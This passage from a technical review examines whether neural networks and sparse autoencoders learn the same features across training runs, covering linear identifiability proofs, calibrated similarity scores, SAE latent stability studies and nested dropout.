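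Here the convolutional network and the autoencoder had similar selection results, unlike in the simulation. The autoencoder placed patches with a high proportion of tumour cells much more consistently than those with a low proportion. A biologist could therefore trust the same aligned feature more for tissue with a high proportion of tumour cells.

### When equal predictions imply a shared subspace

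The experiment shows that subspaces can recur, but not why they should. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that in many models the predictions determine the final features up to an invertible linear map. The models compute the probability of a label *y* for an input *x* as

*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)ᵀ*g*(*y*)) / *N*(*x*)

where *f*(*x*) holds the *M* features of the last hidden layer, *g*(*y*) holds the *M* weights for that label, and *N*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Image classifiers often have this form. So do language models such as GPT-2, whose labels are the possible next tokens.

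The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose two runs give every label the same probability on every input. They then agree on the log odds between any two labels *a* and *b*. Since *N*(*x*) cancels, these log odds are (*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*))ᵀ*f*(*x*).
2. Choose *M* pairs of labels. Put their weight differences in the columns of a matrix *L* for the first run and *L′* for the second. Equal log odds mean that *L*ᵀ*f*(*x*) = *L′*ᵀ*f′*(*x*).
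3. If both matrices are invertible, *f*(*x*) = (*L*ᵀ)⁻¹*L′*ᵀ*f′*(*x*). The matrix (*L*ᵀ)⁻¹*L′*ᵀ does not depend on *x*, so one linear map relates the two runs on every input.

The second and third steps require at least *M* + 1 labels, and the labels' weight differences must span all *M* dimensions. A classifier with 512 final features and 10 classes has too few labels. GPT-2 has enough labels, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer features.

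The proof also covers only the last hidden layer and assumes exactly equal predictions, while real runs match only approximately. Even under these conditions, it guarantees a shared subspace but not shared axes. An activation function may restrict the possible maps further, as it does in the identifiability theorems for ReLU networks.

Roeder and colleagues first checked the theorem on a simulated task with 18 classes and two features, where the canonical correlation between two runs rose close to its maximum during training. In networks trained to match the top and bottom halves of CIFAR-10 images, the correlation between runs increased with training time, data and the number of hidden units. They also compared GPT-2 models of four different sizes, rather than repeated runs of one model, and found that the last layers were more similar across models than three earlier layers were.

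Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to earlier layers. Suppose two runs give the same outputs, and the later part of each network preserves distances between its inputs. Then the distances between points in each hidden layer equal those in the output, so the two hidden layers have the same distances and can differ only by a rotation and a shift. If the later layers stretch or shrink distances slightly, the hidden layers still agree approximately up to a rotation and a shift, with an error that grows with the distortion.

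They then measured how well different maps aligned real pairs of runs. The errors below are fractions of the greatest distance between activations:

| Model | Best reordering | Best rotation | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a language model | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18, an image network | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Allowing rotations produced most of the improvement, and allowing any linear map added only a little. But both left a fair amount of error, so these runs did not share a subspace exactly. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports a closer fit for nine runs of the smaller Pythia-70M, close enough that an SAE trained on one run works on another after a rotation. It also reports that most SAE directions match across runs without any rotation, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the runs' axes differ at random.

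Nelson and colleagues also tried to fix the axes without comparing the runs. Independent component analysis (ICA) rotates a run's features until they are as statistically independent as possible. Unlike PCA, it can separate two features of equal variance, provided the features are independent and are not normally distributed. In theory, this leaves only the order and signs of the features undetermined. In practice, applying ICA to each run removed only some of the apparently arbitrary rotation. It closed about a quarter of the gap between the best reordering and the best rotation for Pythia-160M, and about 40% for ResNet-18.

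### Why nearly equal predictions are not enough

Nielsen and colleagues proved that the guarantee for the last layer can fail when predictions are only nearly equal. They measured the difference in predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference between two models' log probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. In their construction, each label has its own cluster of inputs, and the second model rearranges the clusters along with the weights for their labels. Both models predict the same label for each input, but no linear map relates their features.

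Making the label weights longer gives the correct label nearly all the probability in both models. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001. The divergence becomes tiny because improbable labels contribute little to it. Two models can both give "cat" nearly all the probability for a picture and still rank "truck" and "ship" in opposite orders. The proof by Roeder and colleagues uses the log odds between all the labels, including improbable ones.

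Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained networks with only two final features on CIFAR-10. In one run, the cluster for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between those for automobiles and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation was only 0.55. This pair shows that similar performance does not guarantee similar features. It is weaker evidence that networks with nearly equal predictions can have different features, because the KL divergence between the two runs was about 1.1. Two features are also unusually few for representing ten classes, and in separate simulations, wider networks learned more similar features.

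A stricter measure of closeness restores the guarantee. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that if two models have similar logits, the scores they convert into probabilities, their features must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence is also enough if no label's probability falls below some minimum *τ*, but the resulting bound contains the factor |log *τ*|/√*τ*. With 50,000 possible tokens, *τ* can be at most 1 in 50,000, so the factor is at least 2,400. The KL divergence between two language models would therefore have to be extremely small for the bound to guarantee anything.

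### Whether high similarity scores survive calibration

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models become more alike internally as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. Their evidence included similarity scores that rose with capability. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue that two features of the method inflate such scores.

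Width and depth can both raise similarity scores by chance. In wider models, chance correlations accumulate as the number of features grows relative to the number of inputs. For two unrelated tables of random numbers with *n* inputs and *d* features each, linear CKA is about *d*/(*n* + *d*), so with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features it is about 0.5. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

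Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that its activations for a picture are paired with the other model's activations for an unrelated caption. They repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers on many shuffled versions and set the new zero at the score that only about 5% of these searches exceed. If that threshold is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

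They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on Procrustes alignment, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. It stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap, the fraction of each input's 10 nearest inputs that are the same in both models. Chance overlap averages only about 0.01 here, whatever the width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the overall geometry.

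The dispute is mainly about whether similarity rises with capability across models trained on different kinds of data, so this does not show that separate runs of one model have dissimilar subspaces. Two runs of one design have the same width and depth, so these effects do not raise one such pair's score more than another's. But they can still raise every score, so a CKA of 0.5 between two seeds means little until the analyst has compared it with the CKA for shuffled inputs.

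In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues object that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper separates the two with a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, the measure links all 1,024 inputs into a tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts how many of the 1,023 links the two trees share.

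After calibration, tree overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size. You and colleagues then gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in length reduced a link's credit to about 0.39, the local measure kept 39% of its original value and the global measure kept 35%. Stricter settings also flattened the rise with model size in both measures. They conclude that models agree on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on distances.

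However, the shortest tree is partly local, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree, which may partly explain why the tree measure and neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968. The results on distances are more convincing, because they compare the same links with and without the extra requirement.

Language models show closer agreement on geometry. Murphy and Brostow compared 23 of them from five families, using a version of CKA that corrects for width. For each of 1,456 words, they calculated the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. Across 207 pairs of models from different families, the average CKA between these sets of directions was 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. They compared layers at fixed relative depths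 instead of searching for the best pair, so neither width nor depth explains the high score. Within families, agreement rose with model size up to about a billion weights, then levelled off.

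## Whether sparse dictionaries find the same features each time

Two runs that learn the same subspace can still use different axes within it, because reconstruction alone doesn't depend on the choice of axes. A sparse autoencoder also requires that only a few latents be active on each input. Under some conditions, this is enough to determine every direction in the dictionary.

When researchers compare neurons between runs, they retrain the whole network, so the second network may have learned something else. Experiments on SAEs remove this source of variation. Researchers freeze one trained network, record its activations, and train several SAEs on them, usually changing only the SAE's seed. Because the activations are identical, any differences in the learned features must come from the SAEs.

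### How sparsity can fix the axes

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and every activation is a positive or negative multiple of either (1, 0) or (0, 1). If both kinds are equally common and equally large, the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA does not determine a unique pair of axes. Any two axes can also reconstruct every activation perfectly if both can be used at once. But if each activation may use only one direction, the dictionary has to contain (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the dictionary's directions were rotated by 45 degrees, every activation would need both.

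Only the order and scale of the directions can still vary. SAEs usually fix the scale by giving every decoder vector a length of 1 and allowing no negative activations.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, worked out when this holds for larger dictionaries, including those with more directions than the data have dimensions. Let the columns of *D* be the dictionary's directions, and let a code *f* list how strongly each direction is present. The dictionary meets the spark condition at sparsity *k* if, for any two codes with at most *k* nonzero entries,

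*Df* = *Df′* implies *f* = *f′*

The difference between two such codes has at most 2*k* nonzero entries, so the condition holds exactly when any 2*k* of the directions are linearly independent. For example, if three directions of length 1 lie in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the first and third add up to the second. If *k* is 1, this isn't a problem, because the second direction has only one valid code. If *k* is 2, an activation along the second direction has two valid codes, so the condition fails.

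When the spark condition holds and there are enough varied samples, any dictionary of the same size that rebuilds every sample exactly, with at most *k* directions each, must match *D* up to order and scale. The proof is short for *k* = 1. If there is one sample along each direction of *D*, a second dictionary must rebuild each of these samples with a single direction, so every direction in *D* is a multiple of one in the second dictionary. Two directions in *D* cannot be multiples of the same direction, because they would then be parallel, which the spark condition forbids. Since the dictionaries are the same size, their directions match one to one. For larger *k*, Hillar and Sommer compare the subspaces that groups of *k* directions span.

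### Why real activations may not qualify

The theorem assumes a great deal of data. In one version, *k* + 1 random samples for each possible set of *k* active directions are enough. A dictionary of 16 directions with *k* = 3 has 560 such sets, so 2,240 samples are enough. A dictionary of 16,384 with *k* = 64, a common size for SAEs, has more than 10¹⁸⁰ sets. These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer say they could be reduced, but no SAE is trained on anywhere near that many samples.

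The theorem also assumes perfect reconstruction, but the main SAE design in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) leaves about 11% of the variance in GPT-2's activations unexplained. The spark condition may also fail. If a network represents many related features in a small subspace, some will be linear combinations of others, like the three directions in the plane.

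Even if one dictionary is best, training may not find it, so the learned features can still differ between runs. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that SAEs trained on smaller and larger samples converge on the same latents, assuming that the best dictionary is unique up to order and that training reaches it. Collecting more data makes the measured loss more accurate, but it cannot make the best dictionary unique.

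Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about one design in *Position*, which urges researchers to prioritise consistency. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest feature activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, so its codes are exactly sparse. If its encoder also recovers every sparse code from the activation the decoder builds from that code, then two different sparse codes can never give the same activation, and the spark condition follows. Song and colleagues argue that training pushes TopK SAEs towards meeting all the theorem's requirements. That is a reason to expect some consistency, but the theorem guarantees nothing for an SAE that meets them only approximately.

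Their synthetic tests show that the results depend strongly on the dictionary's size. They built data from known directions, matched each SAE's learned features one-to-one with those directions, and scored the SAE by the average cosine similarity of the matched pairs. With 16 true directions in eight dimensions, three active at a time, and 50,000 samples, a TopK SAE of the right size scored 0.97. A standard SAE, which uses ReLU and an L1 penalty on its activations, scored 0.63.

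In another test, the SAE had 160 latents for 80 true directions. It recovered them well (0.95), but two runs agreed less (0.77), because several latents could represent the same direction equally well and different runs kept different ones. With 80 latents for 800 true directions, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement between runs to 0.60. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so researchers can't choose a matching number of latents in advance.

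### How many latents two seeds share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026; results first circulated in January 2025) trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M. Each SAE saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the starting weights differed.

Each latent has an encoder vector, which detects it in the activations, as well as a decoder vector. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to match the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Choosing each latent's nearest neighbour instead of a one-to-one partner gave almost the same figure.

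A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. Random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are nearly at right angles, so this is far closer than chance, but it is looser than the congruence standards that analysts apply to principal components. The exact cut-off matters less than it otherwise would because the similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of poor ones.

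When Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs from nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the curve that best fitted the decline levelled off above zero. Some latents may therefore have no counterpart, however many SAEs one trains.

Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to single characters inside longer words. Latents that appeared in more SAEs had better explanations on average, but a single SAE probably misses some interpretable features.

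The training choices mattered too:

- Wider dictionaries had less overlap. On Llama 3 8B, an SAE with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them between seeds.
- Allowing more active latents per input reduced the overlap.
- Longer training increased it.
- SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at a similar level of sparsity.

The effect of width agrees with the *Atomic Features* study, where the larger dictionary had a smaller share of matches. It may also help explain why earlier work found that GPT-2 SAEs shared more than 90% of their latents, since those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU.

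Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the training objective, which has many local optima. They suspect that TopK increases these differences because tiny changes can switch a latent on or off. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

### How a score of 0.80 can coexist with a share of 42%

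On real activations, Song and colleagues reported an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched latents. They used TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on 500 million tokens from Pythia-160M's residual stream. The 0.80 average doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose's 42%, which is the share of latents that pass a threshold.

| Hypothetical pair of SAEs | Average cosine | Share at 0.7 or above |
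|---|---|---|
| Every match has a cosine of 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% |
| 42% of matches at 0.95, the rest at 0.40 | 0.63 | 42% |

The pair with the higher average shares no latents. An average of 0.80 guarantees only that at least a third of the matches exceed 0.7. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured an average of about 0.5 for TopK SAEs on DINOv2, an image network. As a first approximation, they read this as half the concepts returning and half being replaced. Moderate agreement across all the concepts could also produce that average, as with an average canonical correlation.

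Whatever the measure, though, Song and colleagues' runs were probably more alike than Paulo and Belrose's. About 83% of Song and colleagues' matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Their dictionaries were half as wide, they took activations from a different part of the network, and they compared only decoder vectors. They also tried many settings and reported the most consistent one, so 0.80 is closer to what careful tuning can achieve than to what an ordinary SAE will reach.

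High cosines seem to indicate shared meaning. Song and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how similar the descriptions of two matched latents were. The average was 8.28 for pairs with cosines above 0.58, 4.12 for those between 0.34 and 0.58, and 1.71 for the lowest group. But a matching algorithm can pair latents that represent different features. Ghosh and colleagues give an example from the middle range, in which one SAE's latent for medical topics such as cancer is matched with a latent for mathematical expressions and code.

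Song and colleagues also found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ones, the reverse of Paulo and Belrose's result. According to *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), Paulo and Belrose have suggested that dead latents, which never activate, may explain part of the conflict. A dead latent gets little or no training signal, so training does little to bring it to the same place in each run. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the standard SAE had many rarely active latents, which lowered its average consistency.

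### Latents that almost always or almost never return

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, which let them estimate how often each latent returns, whereas comparing two SAEs shows only whether a latent has a match. Each was a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents and *k* = 64, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 with the same billion tokens in the same order. A latent's reappearance probability is the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contain a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

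The average was about 0.75, but relatively few latents were near it. Many returned in nearly every run, and a smaller group returned in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its reappearance probability is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. They then repeated the analysis with other kinds of SAE:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
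|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch instead of each token. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work under several limits at once, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

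These results support Paulo and Belrose on both disputed points. ReLU SAEs were the most stable, and raising *k* made TopK SAEs less stable. Gerasimov and colleagues see a trade-off between stability and explained variance, because the ReLU SAEs also explained less variance. That trade-off can't fully explain the results. The second ReLU SAE explained almost as much variance as the TopK SAE with *k* = 32, and its share of unstable latents was about a ninth as large, although it used nearly three times as many active latents. JumpReLU matched the best TopK SAE's reconstruction with a third as many unstable latents.

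The percentages depend on the setting. A separate comparison in the same paper gives 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable for what appears to be the same layer, width and *k*. Across GPT-2's layers, the unstable share fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10. Quadrupling the width cut the unstable share at GPT-2's layer 4 to 8.8%, but raised it from 6.2% to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

#### What the unstable latents do

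Unstable latents activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still barely affected the SAE's reconstruction, while removing the stable ones damaged it substantially. GPT-2's next-word predictions followed the same pattern when the researchers replaced its activations with the reconstruction.

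Automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents were often about spelling, such as words that start with "Div", while those of stable latents more often mentioned phrases, such as "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones. In a test of 100 latents, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

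Song and colleagues also found that more frequent latents matched more closely across runs. The rarest latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, while the most frequent had 0.96. The link was less consistent in Paulo and Belrose's results. The most frequent latents usually recurred, but some unmatched latents were active more often than the shared ones.

#### Whether more training removes the instability

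Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B's activations with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The SAEs needed little data to reconstruct activations almost as well as the reference, but much more data for their latents to match the reference's under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. For a BatchTopK SAE, matches rose from 2% of latents with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Shared starting weights may have inflated these figures, because two of the three matched pairs that the paper lists have the same index in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely with independent starting weights.

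Gerasimov and colleagues extended training much further, from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share kept growing, but at a slowing rate. So undertraining explains some of the disagreement between seeds, but apparently not all of it.

#### A control with a random network

To test whether large dictionaries contain recurring latents simply because of how SAEs work, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply and most were unstable, so the recurring latents found in the trained GPT-2 depend on something it learned in training.

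Many latents in the random network still received high scores for how well an automatic description predicted their activity, so these scores did not reveal that the network was random. A latent with a convincing description may therefore be absent from the next run, which is a good reason to measure stability separately.

### Whether unstable latents share a subspace

An unstable latent could be noise, or it could be one of many possible axes for a region that every SAE finds. Gerasimov and colleagues favour the second explanation. They measured the effective rank of each group of decoder vectors, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which the vectors spread. For equal numbers of latents, the unstable group's effective rank was 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable group.

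The unstable features also occupied a similar region in different SAEs. The main directions of the unstable group in one SAE described the unstable group in another almost as well as the group they came from. A classifier trained to pick out unstable decoder vectors in one SAE worked about equally well on a different one.

This is suggestive, but the shared region is large. Its effective rank is roughly 450 to 500 in a 768-dimensional space, where a 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of the variance of completely random vectors. Some of the agreement between seeds is therefore expected by chance.

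Gerasimov and colleagues showed the proposed mechanism more clearly in a synthetic model with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly. The 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, even though the SAEs agreed on the plane itself much more than expected by chance.

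Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails for every *k* above 1 and the guarantee no longer applies. The model shows that a crowded subspace can produce unstable latents but, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, not that the unstable latents in real language models arise this way.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a related reason to expect several valid dictionaries. Some concepts may vary continuously along a curve or surface, known as a manifold, instead of having one direction each. An SAE can use a small group of latents that span the manifold, or it can tile the manifold with latents that each cover a small part. If the months of the year formed a circle, for instance, one SAE might use two latents for the circle's plane, and another might divide the circle into twelve stretches,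 starting at any point, with one latent for each.

### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues asked whether measurements from a single SAE could identify them. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each setting and up to a billion tokens. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both other runs, and unstable if it had no such match in either. They excluded latents that matched in only one of the other runs.

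The stable share was about 64% with *k* = 64 and 56% with *k* = 128, but only 3.4% with *k* = 256. At *k* = 256, 69% of the latents were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so at most 512 directions can be linearly independent, and 256 is therefore also the largest *k* for which the spark condition could hold. It is unclear whether this contributed to the drop in stability.

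For *k* = 64, Lim and colleagues used six statistics about each latent in a simple classifier to predict whether the latent was stable. The classifier's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one, was 0.869. Activation frequency alone scored 0.610, and guessing would score 0.5.

The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. It scored 0.816. Latents in crowded regions were more likely to return. Lim and colleagues had expected isolated latents to be more stable, because they would have to appear with every seed, while a crowded region would leave room for rotation.

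A classifier trained on Pythia-70M also worked on larger Pythia models, where it scored within 0.012 of classifiers trained on those models' own latents. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772, against 0.823 for GPT-2's own classifier, but only after the researchers rescaled the statistics to suit GPT-2. Classifiers transferred badly from early to late in SAE training. When the classifier's data came from SAEs trained on 50 million tokens, it scored at most 0.697 on SAEs trained on a billion.

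#### Whether crowding creates false matches

Crowding and stability both depend on cosines between decoder vectors, so the link between them could be an artefact. Lim and colleagues tested this by rotating the second dictionary at random before matching. Rotation preserves the angles within that dictionary, and so its crowded regions, but destroys any correspondence with the first. After the rotation, no pair reached a cosine of 0.7, so the researchers instead labelled the closest matches as stable, in the same proportion as before. Crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (0.501), which suggests that the link requires the two dictionaries to correspond and doesn't come from crowding alone.

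A crowded region may contain so many directions that one of them is bound to be within 46 degrees of a given latent, even if it represents something else. If the latents tiled a manifold, for example, each tile in one SAE would have some tile nearby in another. Lim and colleagues therefore compared when the latents were active. A stable latent and its best match had a typical correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. If the tiles had only shifted between runs, a latent should have overlapped with two neighbours instead of matching one so closely.

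#### Whether this fits the shared-subspace account

Lim and colleagues take the activity test as evidence against the idea that a shared subspace explains the stable matches. But Gerasimov and colleagues use subspaces mainly to explain the latents that do not recur across runs, and the activity test covers only those that do. So although the test shows that the stable matches are real, it can't show whether the unmatched latents are mixtures of one another.

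The crowding result is a more serious problem for the synthetic model, in which the unstable features are the crowded ones. Twenty directions spread evenly around a plane would have an average cosine of 0.53 with their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.3 for 100 random directions in 32 dimensions. In Pythia and GPT-2, crowded latents are the stable ones, so most unstable latents there probably do not lie packed together in a plane or a similar arrangement.

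A larger subspace could reconcile the two studies. Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting had about 1,600 unstable latents, and that many directions can spread through 450 dimensions with hardly any of them close together. Unstable latents might therefore occupy a somewhat restricted region and still be isolated within it. Measuring crowding and effective rank on the same dictionaries would test this.

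Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded latents recur across runs because they represent important concepts, which get many latents in every run, while isolated latents more often arise by chance from the starting weights. This is plausible, but so far it is only an interpretation of a correlation.

### Attempts to make dictionaries more stable

In archetypal SAEs, Fel and colleagues required each decoder vector to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one, and reported much more stable dictionaries. But Brzozowski and Chung found that the decoders in different runs had started from identical directions. When they gave the runs different random starts on Pythia-160M, the average distance between dictionaries (1 minus the cosine to the nearest latent) was about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs, so the restriction slowed convergence in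 this setting.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added an L2 penalty on the SAE's weights. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, this raised the share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. However, the penalty also killed about 90% of the latents. With *k* = 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so about 600 met the rule. Without the penalty, the number would be at most about 330 (2% of 16,384), so the number of shared latents grew much less than their share of live latents.

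Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works mostly by shrinking the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose's results on dictionary width make that likely, but nobody has yet compared the penalised SAE with an ordinary one of about 1,700 latents. Baseline stability was also unusually low. Lim and colleagues found far more stable latents in the same layer of the same model, though they used a narrower dictionary and a looser rule for counting a latent as stable.

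Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary of the original size from the remaining latents with the highest reappearance probabilities. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. The method requires training several SAEs first. The further training also moved some of the chosen latents towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions are useful for the ordinary objective even though they vary between seeds.

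## Whether imposing an order on learned features makes them stable

Researchers have imposed an order on learned features to see whether they would then recur across training runs, as principal components do. In linear autoencoders, where the result can be worked out exactly, an imposed order recovers the principal components, but only if their variances differ. In SAEs, where researchers mostly have to measure the result, an imposed order mainly improves the numbering of the features, and it can replace a true feature with a blend that returns on every run.

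### How nested dropout orders a code

Nested dropout, the method that Rippel and colleagues introduced, changes how an autoencoder with *K* code coordinates trains. For each training example:

1. The encoder computes all *K* coordinates.
2. The program draws a number *b* between 1 and *K* at random.
3. It sets every coordinate after the *b*th to zero.
4. The decoder rebuilds the input from what remains, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

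Over many draws, this minimises

*L* = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … + *p*_K*L*_K

where *L*_b is the reconstruction error with only the first *b* coordinates (a prefix of the code) and *p*_b is the probability of drawing *b*. The first coordinate is present in every draw, and the last only when *b* equals *K*.

In one example, the data has variances of 3 and 1 along its two principal components, the code has two coordinates, and the two prefixes are equally likely. Both coordinates together can rebuild the data perfectly on any pair of axes, so *L*₂ is 0. If the axes are perpendicular and the first is at an angle *φ* to the first principal component, the first coordinate alone leaves an error of 3 − 2cos²*φ*.

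| Axes | *L*₁ | *L*₂ | Nested dropout loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components in order | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rotated by 30 degrees | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Principal components swapped | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

A plain autoencoder's loss is *L*₂, which is the same in all three rows. Nested dropout has a different loss in each, so it rules out both the swap and the rotation.

The whole order is fixed only if every prefix has a nonzero probability of being drawn. Only *L*_b depends on the order of coordinates *b* and *b* + 1, because every other prefix contains both or neither. If *p*_b is zero, swapping those two coordinates does not change the overall loss.

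### What the exact result requires

Rippel and colleagues proved that every best solution under nested dropout is also a best solution for the plain autoencoder, so imposing the order doesn't make reconstruction worse. Their proof relies on a special property of PCA: the best plane for reconstructing the data contains the best line, the best three-dimensional subspace contains the best plane, and so on. The principal components therefore minimise *L*₁, *L*₂ and all the other terms at once. Any solution that does equally well under nested dropout must also minimise every term.

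That requirement fixes the directions but not the scale of the coordinates. With two coordinates, the first alone must rebuild the data as well as any single direction could, so its decoder vector must lie along *v*₁ and its value must be a multiple of the score *s*₁. The pair together must rebuild *s*₁*v*₁ + *s*₂*v*₂, so the second coordinate must supply *s*₂*v*₂. A code of (10*s*₁, *s*₂/2) works as well as (*s*₁, *s*₂) if the decoder vectors change to *v*₁/10 and 2*v*₂.

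Rippel and colleagues get exactly the PCA solution by adding an orthonormality constraint, which makes the decoder vectors perpendicular and of length 1. They say the constraint eliminates leftover rotations and scalings, but by the argument above only scalings are left. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* gives the same set of solutions, with one free scale per coordinate. Oftadeh, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Eliminating the Invariance on the Loss Landscape of Linear Autoencoders*, similarly obtained ordered eigenvectors of arbitrary length from a loss equivalent to nested dropout with equal probabilities. Rippel and colleagues call the solution unique in their theorem, but the signs remain arbitrary even with the orthonormality constraint.

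The theorem also needs distinct eigenvalues, which its statement doesn't mention. With equal variances, as before, the objective is the same at every angle. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* states this assumption openly and also shows how the gap and the order interact. When coordinates *i* and *j* rotate slightly away from the solution, the curvature of the loss is

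(*λ*ᵢ − *λ*ⱼ)(*q*ᵢ − *q*ⱼ)

where *λ*ᵢ is the variance along component *i* and *q*ᵢ is the probability that nested dropout keeps coordinate *i*. The data supply the eigenvalue gap and the training method supplies the difference in *q*. If either is zero, so is the product, and the axes can rotate freely. To separate components of equal variance, Kanavati and colleagues use statistical independence instead, as ICA does.

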